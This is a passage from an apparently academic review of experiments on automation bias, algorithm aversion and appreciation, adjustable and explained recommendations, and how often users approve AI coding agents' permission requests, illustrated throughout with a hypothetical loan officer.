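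"Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that participants were less likely to choose a model's forecasts over a human's after seeing the model perform, even if they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Participants who had seen no forecasts were more willing to bet on the model, so the results don't show that people reject algorithms from the outset. Participants also had to rely entirely on either the model or the human, and the same researchers later found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts.

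Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they call algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and could revise their estimate after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. Rosbach and colleagues put the average weight on algorithmic advice in this research at about 0.45, compared with typically 0.3 for advice in general.

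Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and how attractive one person would find another. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The experiments on automation bias, aversion and appreciation put people in quite different positions:

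| | Skitka and colleagues | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | How to respond to each event | Whose future forecasts to use | How far to revise an estimate |
| What the researchers compare | Having an aid and having none | Choosing a model and choosing a human | The same advice with different labels |
| What the person knows about errors | The aid can fail, and the gauges are always right | How far off the model's past forecasts were, if she saw them | Nothing about past performance |
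| What accepting the output costs her | Nothing, and it saves checking | Her say in every later forecast | Little, since she can move part of the way |

A loan officer could rely on a model in some situations and oppose it in others without changing her opinion of algorithms. She might give its estimate of default risk more weight than a junior colleague's, vote against replacing officers with it after it misjudges the risk of lending to several bakeries, and still accept its recommendations without reading them at the end of a long day.

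Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile aversion with appreciation in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis of 163 studies. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires treating someone as an individual. Otherwise, they prefer a human. Most people would therefore accept an algorithm that searches bank records for fraud but not one that replaces their therapist, however capable it is.

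This framework accounts for much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the model make mistakes, which lowered their opinion of its ability. Logg and colleagues' participants preferred the algorithm when guessing a stranger's weight, a task that calls for no personal treatment. The framework has more difficulty explaining why participants also preferred it for predicting romantic attraction, which is a very personal matter. It can explain why people avoid a model they have just seen outperform a person, because it concerns perceived capability, which may differ from actual capability. But anyone who applies the framework to a new system has to measure those perceptions in advance, because otherwise it can be made to fit any result.

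The meta-analysis also combines studies of how people feel about AI with studies of what they do when they can use it, although attitudes and behaviour can differ, just as stated trust and reliance can. In lending, the person with the preference may not be the person who complies. The bakery owner might want a human to consider his circumstances, but his preference doesn't show how the officer will treat the recommendation. The framework probably predicts which systems people will welcome better than it predicts how often they will comply with them.

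### Is it the machine or any adviser?

In three experiments in the Netherlands, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found no evidence that people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. We would expect such a difference if people deferred to machines in particular. In the first experiment, 605 people received a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The second experiment involved another 904 people, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants.

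This does not contradict Skitka's experiment, which compared having an automated aid with having no aid. Suppose 40% of a lender's officers follow an algorithm against the evidence, and 40% follow a senior colleague against the same evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's comparison would show no automation bias, but the lender would still have a problem with officers who don't weigh the evidence. These experiments therefore don't show that people check what algorithms tell them.

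*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides a second comparison of this kind, between 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

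Members of the public switched in 12.1% of cases after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice. Cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The description of the adviser's testing affected cadets more than whether the adviser was human or AI. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. This description made almost no difference to the public.

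Advice can also be more persuasive when it fits what people already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In their second experiment, they varied the ethnic background of the person the decision concerned. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype of that person's group. The researchers found no significant difference in this effect between algorithmic and human advice, though they had reason to expect a stronger effect with algorithms, because a seemingly neutral calculation could make a prejudiced decision feel legitimate.

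The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that relied on nationality to predict risk in childcare benefit cases. This is plausible, but the earlier experiments tested the general public, and civil servants might have behaved differently even without the scandal. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

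Selective adherence matters for any lender that employs officers to correct its model. If the model unfairly rates immigrant shopkeepers as poor risks, and an officer also believes they are, she will correct its mistakes about other applicants but not about them. Her overall override rate could still look normal.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias occurred in 9.0% of the public's decisions and 3.9% of the cadets'. Rosbach and colleagues report about 7% for their pathology experts. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies count different kinds of error and divide them by different totals, and other studies use still other totals.

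| Source | Rate | What counts as an error | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | A right assessment becomes wrong after wrong AI output | All assessments made with AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 9.0% (public), 3.9% (cadets) | A switch to the AI's wrong answer | The easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues, statistical model | 18.2% (public), 8.3% (cadets) | The same | The easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
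| Berger and colleagues | 20% | Giving up a right first answer | Cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong |
| Skitka | 65% | Following a wrong instruction | Wrong instructions |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 54% to 80%, depending on experience | A wrong rating | Mammograms with a wrong AI rating |

The same behaviour can produce almost any of these rates. The loan officer in the earlier example had an over-reliance rate of 40% or 20%, depending on the denominator. The same officer would score 3% on Rosbach and colleagues' measure and 15% under Kahn and colleagues' statistical model.

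A rate that covers all decisions also depends on how often the system fails. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, automation bias cannot exceed 5% by Rosbach and colleagues' measure, even if nobody checks its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A lender that improves its model could therefore lower the rate across all decisions while its officers become worse at catching the remaining errors.

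The gap between the cadets and the public may partly reflect skill at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by taking advice. If both groups were as accurate in the scored rounds as in practice, and the advice was wrong half of the time, then the public abandoned a right answer about 35% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and the cadets about 10%. Kahn and colleagues adjust for practice scores in their statistical model and the gap remains, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Also, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI.

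Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of decisions in both groups, which seems far too high. They count everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer. About half of the advice was correct, so a 45% rate would mean that participants rejected around 90% of the correct advice. The figure probably includes participants whose first answer was already correct.

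Even a corrected figure would measure under-reliance rather than algorithm aversion specifically, because people can reject a machine's advice out of confidence in their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement. The case doesn't show whether the crew would have accepted the same identification from a human lookout.

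Rosbach and colleagues had experts assess 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, assess them again with an AI. They counted an assessment as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), experts changed from right to wrong when the AI output was wrong, and in 29 they changed from wrong to right when the output was right.

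By that count, the experts' changes in the AI's direction did slightly more harm than good. Yet the AI reduced the average error of their estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. These results are compatible because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing the threshold, or cross it after a small move in the wrong direction. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

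### Both tendencies in the same person

The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study sometimes accepted wrong output from the AI, but they were also reluctant to accept output that contradicted them. They followed the AI across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, and their reluctance did not depend on whether the AI was right. These are group totals, so they don't show how many individuals made both kinds of error. But one person could make both, because someone who can't distinguish good advice from bad and accepts a quarter of it will follow some wrong recommendations and reject many right ones.

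A person can also be biased towards a system on one task and averse to it on another. Qin and colleagues' framework suggests that a loan officer might accept a model's estimate of default risk, because it seems like a matter of calculation, but reject the repayment period it proposes for a particular bakery. If she shows selective adherence, she may also treat the same recommendation differently depending on the applicant.

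Her attitude may also change over time. An officer who has seen 50 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to open the file for the next one. If that loan defaults in a way she could have foreseen, she may lose confidence in the model, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did, and reject recommendations that are as good as the first 50. But she has to find out about the error first, and automation bias makes that less likely. Skitka's students could not lose confidence in the aid over events that it failed to report and they did not notice.

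A loan officer learns which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so after a few years she might override many of the model's approvals and hardly any of its refusals.

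## Advice, adjustable recommendations and full delegation

Users' control over the final decision can affect whether they use a decision-support system and how closely they follow its recommendations. A loan officer may be more willing to use a model if she can change its recommendations, but she may then change some that were right. A lender that measures only how often final decisions match the model's recommendations can't tell whether an officer disagreed with the model or never consulted it.

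Chugunova and Sele's review suggested that people accept support from a machine but dislike giving up the decision. If so, more people should choose a system when they can change its output. Several experiments test this by offering some participants a model with fixed output and others the same model with adjustable output.

### How much control people want

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model built on the same nine facts, and they knew its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

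One group of participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered forecasts, and only 32% chose the model's. In a second group, participants who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third group, those who chose the model could overrule ten of its 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move the model's forecasts. The share who chose to use the model was 47% when its output was fixed, 71% when they could change it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. A change of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5, yet almost as many people chose the model with that limit as with a limit of 10. Those who chose it changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to,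 with average changes of 5.0 percentiles under the limit of 10, 2.6 under the limit of 5 and 1.3 under the limit of 2.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but not necessarily much. The wording of the options may also have affected participants' choices. In the first study, participants with a fixed model could "use only" its estimates, whereas those with an adjustable model could change its estimates "if need be", which sounds less drastic. The desire for control also extends to human forecasts. In a supplementary study, people were more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them.

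In both main studies, the groups with an adjustable model made more accurate forecasts than the group with a fixed one because more of their members used the model, not because they were better forecasters.

These participants chose before they had seen the model make mistakes, and algorithm aversion tends to appear after people see such mistakes. In a third study, researchers therefore assigned 818 people a method for making ten forecasts, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to think it forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again. Limiting adjustments also led to better forecasts in the second round than allowing unlimited ones.

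Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with 280 people and a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and the model was typically off by 80. Of the participants with a fixed model, 51.1% chose it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles. Charts of how the model used each factor made little difference, with 63.9% of participants who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not.

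Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the adjustments cost. The average error of a group is

average error = share using the model × users' error + share forecasting alone × their error

In the group with a fixed model, the average error was 128.3 bicycles. If the 51.1% who used the model were off by 80, the rest must have been off by about 179. In the group with limited adjustments, the average error was 109.5. If those who refused the model were again off by 179, those who used and adjusted it were off by about 85. On these figures, adjusting the model added about five bicycles to the error of each forecast, but using the adjustable model instead of forecasting alone reduced the error by about 94.

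This estimate assumes that the people who refused an adjustable model were as bad at forecasting as those who refused a fixed one, which may not be true. It also averages over people whose changes improved the forecast and people whose changes made it worse. Bohlen and colleagues found that 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had access to its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on a model, but they usually need to see its predictions to do so.

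### When the alternative is another person

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the maths-test task to test their own hypothesis, but participants could not forecast alone. Instead, the 292 participants, 54% of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, chose between a statistical model's forecasts and those another person had made in an earlier session. Sele and Chugunova selected human forecasts within two percentiles of the model's and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

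Participants made this choice four times, before each block of five students. For 108 of them, the forecast they received became their answer, so they had delegated the decision. The other 184 saw the forecast already filled in and could change it by any amount. During the experiment, nobody learned how accurate the forecasts were. At the end, the researchers picked one of each participant's 20 answers at random and paid 15 Swiss francs if it was within five percentiles of the truth, and less if it was further away.

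The participants who delegated chose the model 66% of the time, although they knew it was no better than a person. Those who could adjust the forecasts chose it 7 percentage points more often. They were more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41) but slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4.

Participants who could adjust the forecasts changed 63% of them. They changed the model's forecasts as often as a person's, but by a slightly smaller amount. (The researchers' own summary, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, instead describes participants as less likely to adjust the model's forecasts.)

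Sele and Chugunova were most concerned about how participants handled the worst forecasts, the quarter that were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the worst forecasts by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. The researchers conclude that human oversight made people more willing to use the algorithm but lowered accuracy, and that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

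The first half of this conclusion applies only to the choice between a model's forecast and a person's. Everyone in the experiment used one or the other, so the extra 7 points represent people who preferred the model, not people who would otherwise have used no system. The researchers also warned those who could adjust the forecasts that they would receive the source they had not chosen 40% of the time, whereas those who delegated always got their choice. People may think less carefully about a choice that might not count, and a 7-point effect is small enough for this to matter.

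The loss of accuracy was also small, at about 3% of the average error. If adjusting made no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The participants had little opportunity to improve on the forecasts. They saw the same facts the model used, received no feedback, and were mostly young people in Switzerland judging American teenagers. The officers at the Chinese lender, by contrast, meet each applicant for half an hour and may learn something that isn't in the model's data.

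The finding about the worst forecasts has a similar weakness. Suppose a student's profile suggests an average score, but she comes near the top. The model has already used everything in the profile, so nothing on the screen shows that its forecast is far too low. A fairer test of an emergency brake would include errors a careful person could catch, such as a missing digit in the bakery owner's income. The experiment gives better evidence of a different problem, which is that people changed most of the forecasts without any particular reason to think they could improve them.

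The most important difference from the earlier experiments is what participants did if they rejected the model.

| | Alternative to the model | Chose the model when output was fixed | Chose the model when they could adjust it | Accuracy of the group that could adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | Own forecasts | 32% | 73% to 76% | Better |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | Own forecasts | 47% | 68% to 71% | Better |
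| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecasts | 51% | 74% | Better |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's equally accurate forecasts | 66% | 73% | Slightly worse |

In the first three rows, people who rejected the model usually made worse forecasts, so accuracy rose when the option to adjust its forecasts led more of them to use it. In the last row, people who rejected the model received equally good forecasts from someone else, so greater use of the model could not improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge this limitation and add that the result might differ with expert monitors or different information.

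A lender whose officers can ignore its model might gain from letting them adjust its recommendations, even if most of their adjustments are bad, because more officers may then use the model. If the lender already requires every officer to use it, adjustability can't increase use, so the adjustments have to improve decisions or serve some other purpose, such as giving applicants a person who can hear their case.

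### Letting people configure the system

Some systems let people influence a recommendation before it appears. Solomon's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, examined whether this makes people more likely to follow the recommendation. In the first experiment, 168 people predicted the scores of 12 baseball games from team statistics, without being told the teams' names. A system then recommended a score for each game.

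Before seeing the recommendation, 49 participants could choose up to five statistics for the system to emphasise. They did not know that their choices had no effect. Solomon had fixed the recommendations in advance, so that eight gave the exact final score and four gave the wrong winner. The other 119 participants received the same recommendations from a system they could not configure. Each saw settings chosen by a participant with similar views about which statistics mattered.

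The people who thought they had configured the system were about 7 percentage points more likely to pick the winner it recommended. They accepted poor recommendations more often and rejected good ones less often, and their total scores did not differ significantly from everyone else's. In signal detection terms, believing they had configured the system seems to have lowered their threshold for accepting a recommendation without making them better at judging it.

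These participants did not seem to think they had improved the system. When Solomon asked people how well they expected it to perform, the two groups gave similar answers. Those who configured it felt much more in control of its accuracy and found it more important to their decisions, but did not rate its predictions as significantly more accurate. Participants in both groups were also more likely to accept a recommendation if the team it favoured was stronger on the statistics that the system supposedly emphasised. An officer who tells a model to emphasise repayment history might likewise accept its refusal of the bakery owner because he has two late payments, whatever the rest of his file contains.

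Solomon first tested the group that configured the system and then the other group, instead of assigning people at random, so some of the difference could come from who signed up early. In a later experiment, he used an exercise recommendation system in which the settings did change the output. Again, people who had configured the system agreed with its recommendations more often than people who received recommendations of similar quality without configuring anything.

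Research on business forecasting fits this result. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites studies in which control over the choice of model increased satisfaction and reduced later adjustments. This may be because users pick better models, since they are often good at avoiding the worst ones, or because they accept whatever forecasts come from a model they helped choose. A company that saw fewer adjustments would need to check forecast accuracy to find out which explanation was right.

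*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce people's aversion to algorithms. On average, the interventions reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a normal curve, a typical person who received one of these interventions would be less averse than about 59% of people who did not. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, reducing aversion by 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 71%.

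Capogrosso and colleagues consider some approaches promising, such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. These might help a lender whose officers ignore a good model. But neither helps an officer judge whether a particular recommendation is right, and both could make her just as willing to follow a bad model.

### Does less automation keep people alert?

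A designer who worries about automation bias might have the system do less, for example by estimating the risk of default without recommending whether to approve the loan. The loan officer would then have to decide for herself, and might read the file more carefully first.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for a supervisory-control task, in which a person oversees an automated process and deals with its faults. The aids did different amounts of this work. Participants performed better and found the task less demanding with an aid than without one, and the size of these benefits depended on how much the aid did. Those who had used the most automated aid had more difficulty returning to manual work. However, complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids.

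One explanation is that even the least automated aid gives people a reason to stop examining the evidence themselves. A loan officer who sees a 12% risk of default beside a 10% limit knows what the lender's policy requires, even if the system never displays the word "deny". If she doesn't open the bakery's accounts, it makes little difference whether she or the system makes the decision. Less automation may still be worthwhile because it keeps her in practice in case the system fails, but it does not by itself make her check the estimate.

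### Defaults and the cost of correcting

The default effect is people's tendency to keep the option that takes effect if they do nothing. Keeping the default saves effort, and people may also take the default as a sign of what the organisation wants. They may feel more responsible for harm that follows from changing it than from keeping it. An officer with a pre-filled refusal on her screen may have all three reasons to send it.

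Some public institutions use systems whose recommendations officials can adjust. In Catalonia, RisCanvi predicts the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and an official then confirms or modifies the assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which reports two experiments that simulate this arrangement, describes an interface with one button to confirm and another to modify, so officials never have to state a judgement of their own. They agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

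These two numbers don't show how often officials should have disagreed. A prisoner can have a much higher risk than average and still be unlikely to reoffend, so a "high risk" assessment may be reasonable even if he never commits another crime. Agreement also doesn't prove that the default influenced officials. It probably has some influence, but measuring it would require a comparison with officials who start from a blank form.

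Sele and Chugunova's participants also started from pre-filled answers, and they changed 63% of them. This is 20 times the Catalan officials' rate, but the two rates are not directly comparable as measures of independence. The participants answered on a percentile scale, where moving from 52 to 55 counts as a change, whereas an official has to change the assessment itself. The participants also had nothing to do except make forecasts, and could change one by typing a new number.

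The effort of an override can matter even to someone who weighs up each case carefully. Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability p that a recommendation is wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation gains the lender an amount V, overriding a right one loses it the same amount, and the override takes work that costs C. It is then worth overriding if

pV − (1 − p)V > C, or p > ½ + C / 2V

If V is 1,000 yuan and an override costs nothing, she should override whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If she has to write a memo that takes 400 yuan worth of her time, she should override only if she is at least 70% sure the recommendation is wrong. In practice, the officer writes the memo while the lender bears most of the loss. If she cares about the lender's money only half as much as her own time, V is worth 500 yuan to her, and she will override only if she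 is at least 90% sure.

People who change recommendations on a whim, as many of Sele and Chugunova's participants seem to have done, might make better decisions if each change took a little work. But requiring a lot of work can discourage people from looking for errors. If the officer will rarely be sure enough to justify writing the memo, she has little reason to spend 20 minutes reading the accounts.

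*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Some participants had to correct any suggestion they flagged as wrong, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Since participants made corrections only after spotting an error, the requirement should not have made errors harder to see, but it seems to have made people less inclined to look for them.

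Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the result may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. An employer can change the effort needed to correct a recommendation more easily than its employees' attitudes. For example, a lender could let officers flag a doubtful recommendation with one click and have someone else work out the right terms.

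### Agents that ask for approval

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. If it asks before each step, the user gets a long series of recommendations, each of which she can accept with a keystroke. If she lets it proceed without asking, she has delegated those steps, though she can usually still interrupt.

People are more hesitant to let an AI act for them than to ask its advice, at least when they imagine doing so. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people how three AI advisers responded to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Participants then chose which adviser they would use in new situations. They rejected all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only give advice, and 38% of the time when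 it would act on their behalf. The advisers reflected each participant's values to varying degrees, so participants apparently did not always let an adviser act for them even when it shared their values. But the tasks were hypothetical, and delegating them saved participants no work.

Delegation can save programmers work, and Anthropic has published figures on how they use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%.

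It would be easy to conclude that these users have stopped checking. But an approval rate, like any compliance rate, can be the same for a careful user and a careless one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do something harmful. (The figures are invented, apart from the approval rate.)

| | User who reads the requests | User who approves 93% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions approved | 930 | 884 |
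| Harmful actions approved | 0 | 46 |
| Good actions refused | 20 | 66 |
| Harmful actions refused | 50 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

Real users are harder to classify than these two. A user may refuse a sound request because she has changed her mind about the task, or approve a doubtful one because she plans to check the finished code and can undo the change.

The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer in which the agent can work without asking. In the company's own use, this reduced the number of requests by 84%. If a sandbox removed 840 harmless requests from the example, a user who refused exactly the 50 harmful ones would see her approval rate fall from 95% to 69%, although her judgement had not changed. She might also be more likely to read the requests,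 because there would be far fewer of them.

Automatic approval is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they approved its actions automatically more often. Some may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. But people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have been different from the start, and they may give it harder tasks. Watching also protects less against actions that take effect at once, such as deleting a database, than against gradual mistakes in code.

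To measure over-reliance, a developer would have to know which approved actions were harmful. The developer could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a request that a careful user should refuse, and count how many people approve it.

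## Recommendations with and without explanations

A lender that leaves the final decision to its loan officers can give them reasons for each recommendation. The reasons might help an officer notice that the model has misjudged an applicant, but they might also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Experiments have found some evidence of both effects, and the result seems to depend partly on how easily people can check the reasons.

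### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have mostly tested feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals, and more recently text written by language models. For the bakery owner, whose estimated risk of default is 12%, they might look like this. (The figures are invented.)

| Kind of explanation | What the officer reads | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Average applicant: 7%. Two late payments: +4 points. Falling sales: +2. Eight years in business: −1. This applicant: 12%." | Whether the payments were late and sales are falling |
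| Similar cases | "Of the 25 past borrowers most like this one, three defaulted." | Whether those borrowers' businesses resemble his |
| Counterfactual | "With one late payment instead of two, the estimate would be 9%, and the recommendation would be to approve." | Whether the second payment was late |
| Free text from a language model | "Recent late payments and weaker sales suggest that the business is short of cash and may struggle with repayments." | Each claim, if she can find the record behind it |

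A feature attribution assigns each input fact a share of the estimate. One common method, SHAP, changes those facts and measures how the model's output changes. Another kind of explanation shows similar cases from the lender's past records. A counterfactual describes a small change to the application that would have changed the recommendation.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues point out in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that explanations of complex models are usually approximations, so they can be incomplete or even misleading. Free-text explanations can be further from how the model works. If one model calculates the risk and a language model writes the reasons, the text may cite weak sales even though they hardly affected the estimate.

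Even an accurate explanation describes only how the model reached its estimate, not the applicant's circumstances. The officer learns that two late payments added four points to the estimate, but not that the bakery owner paid late because his bank had frozen his account by mistake.

### Exposing errors or persuading

Supporters of explanations expect them to expose errors. If the system displays only "deny", the officer doesn't know which of the bakery owner's records to question. If it also lists the late payments, she can ask him about them and discover the bank's mistake. When the reasons are sound, she can follow the recommendation with more confidence. On this view, officers with explanations should follow more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

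The rival prediction is that explanations persuade people whether or not the recommendation is good. An officer may assume that the system is competent because it gives reasons, without examining them. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that even explanations with no useful content could increase trust. If persuasion is the main effect, officers should follow more of both good and bad recommendations. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting a recommendation would fall, but their sensitivity would not improve.

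Explanations can raise officers' accuracy whether they expose the system's errors or only persuade officers to comply. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and officers without explanations follow 70% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, which makes them 66% accurate. If explanations expose errors, officers might follow 80% of the right recommendations and 35% of the wrong ones, which would raise their accuracy to 77%. Explanations that only persuade might increase compliance with both kinds, to 80% and 62%, and accuracy would still rise to 72%. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to measure compliance with wrong recommendations separately.

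### The effect on accuracy

The largest summary of the evidence, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers only accuracy. It combines 33 studies, from 27 articles, in which people chose between set answers. People with explained recommendations were more accurate than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but more accurate than people with unexplained recommendations by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

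If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a recommendation with an explanation adds about six correct decisions per 100. The explanation accounts for about one of those six.

Even that benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

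The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) drew on nine articles and estimated the added benefit at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's estimate is close to theirs but much more precise. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated an expected range of −0.59 to 0.74 for the effect in a new setting. A lender that adds explanations could therefore see a substantial improvement or decline, even though the average effect is close to zero.

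The kind of explanation accounts for little of this variation. Compared with unexplained recommendations, feature attributions improved accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations and showing similar cases improved it by 0.07, while counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, but few of the studies tested this.

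The comparison also has an uneven baseline, because some of the "unexplained" systems displayed confidence levels and others did not. More importantly for compliance, explanations could have led people to follow more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, so that the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

### Following right and wrong advice more often

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a problem in earlier research that seemed to show that explanations helped people make better decisions. In the studies it reviewed, the system alone was more accurate than people, whether they worked alone or with the system. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made participants follow such a system more often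 would have improved their scores.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave an argument for an answer to a logic question.

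People working with the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explaining its recommendations did not improve their performance significantly more than showing its confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. They led participants to accept more recommendations regardless of quality, as the persuasion account predicts.

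A pilot study with beer reviews suggests one reason explanations can lead people to follow wrong recommendations. When the system highlighted only words that supported its recommendation, a reader could stop after a highlighted, cheerful opening and miss the complaint at the end. Another version also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, in a different colour. Participants who saw both kinds of highlighting were less inclined to follow wrong recommendations than those who saw only the supporting words, but they were also less accurate overall.

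A lender could similarly show the bakery owner's strengths next to the late payments. But Bansal and colleagues later tried showing both sides only when the system was unsure, and accuracy was not significantly higher than with other explanations.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. People still have to read the passage to verify a written explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, and they have to estimate calories themselves to check the figures a system assigns to each ingredient in a photo. Such explanations give people little reason to stop accepting the system's answer.

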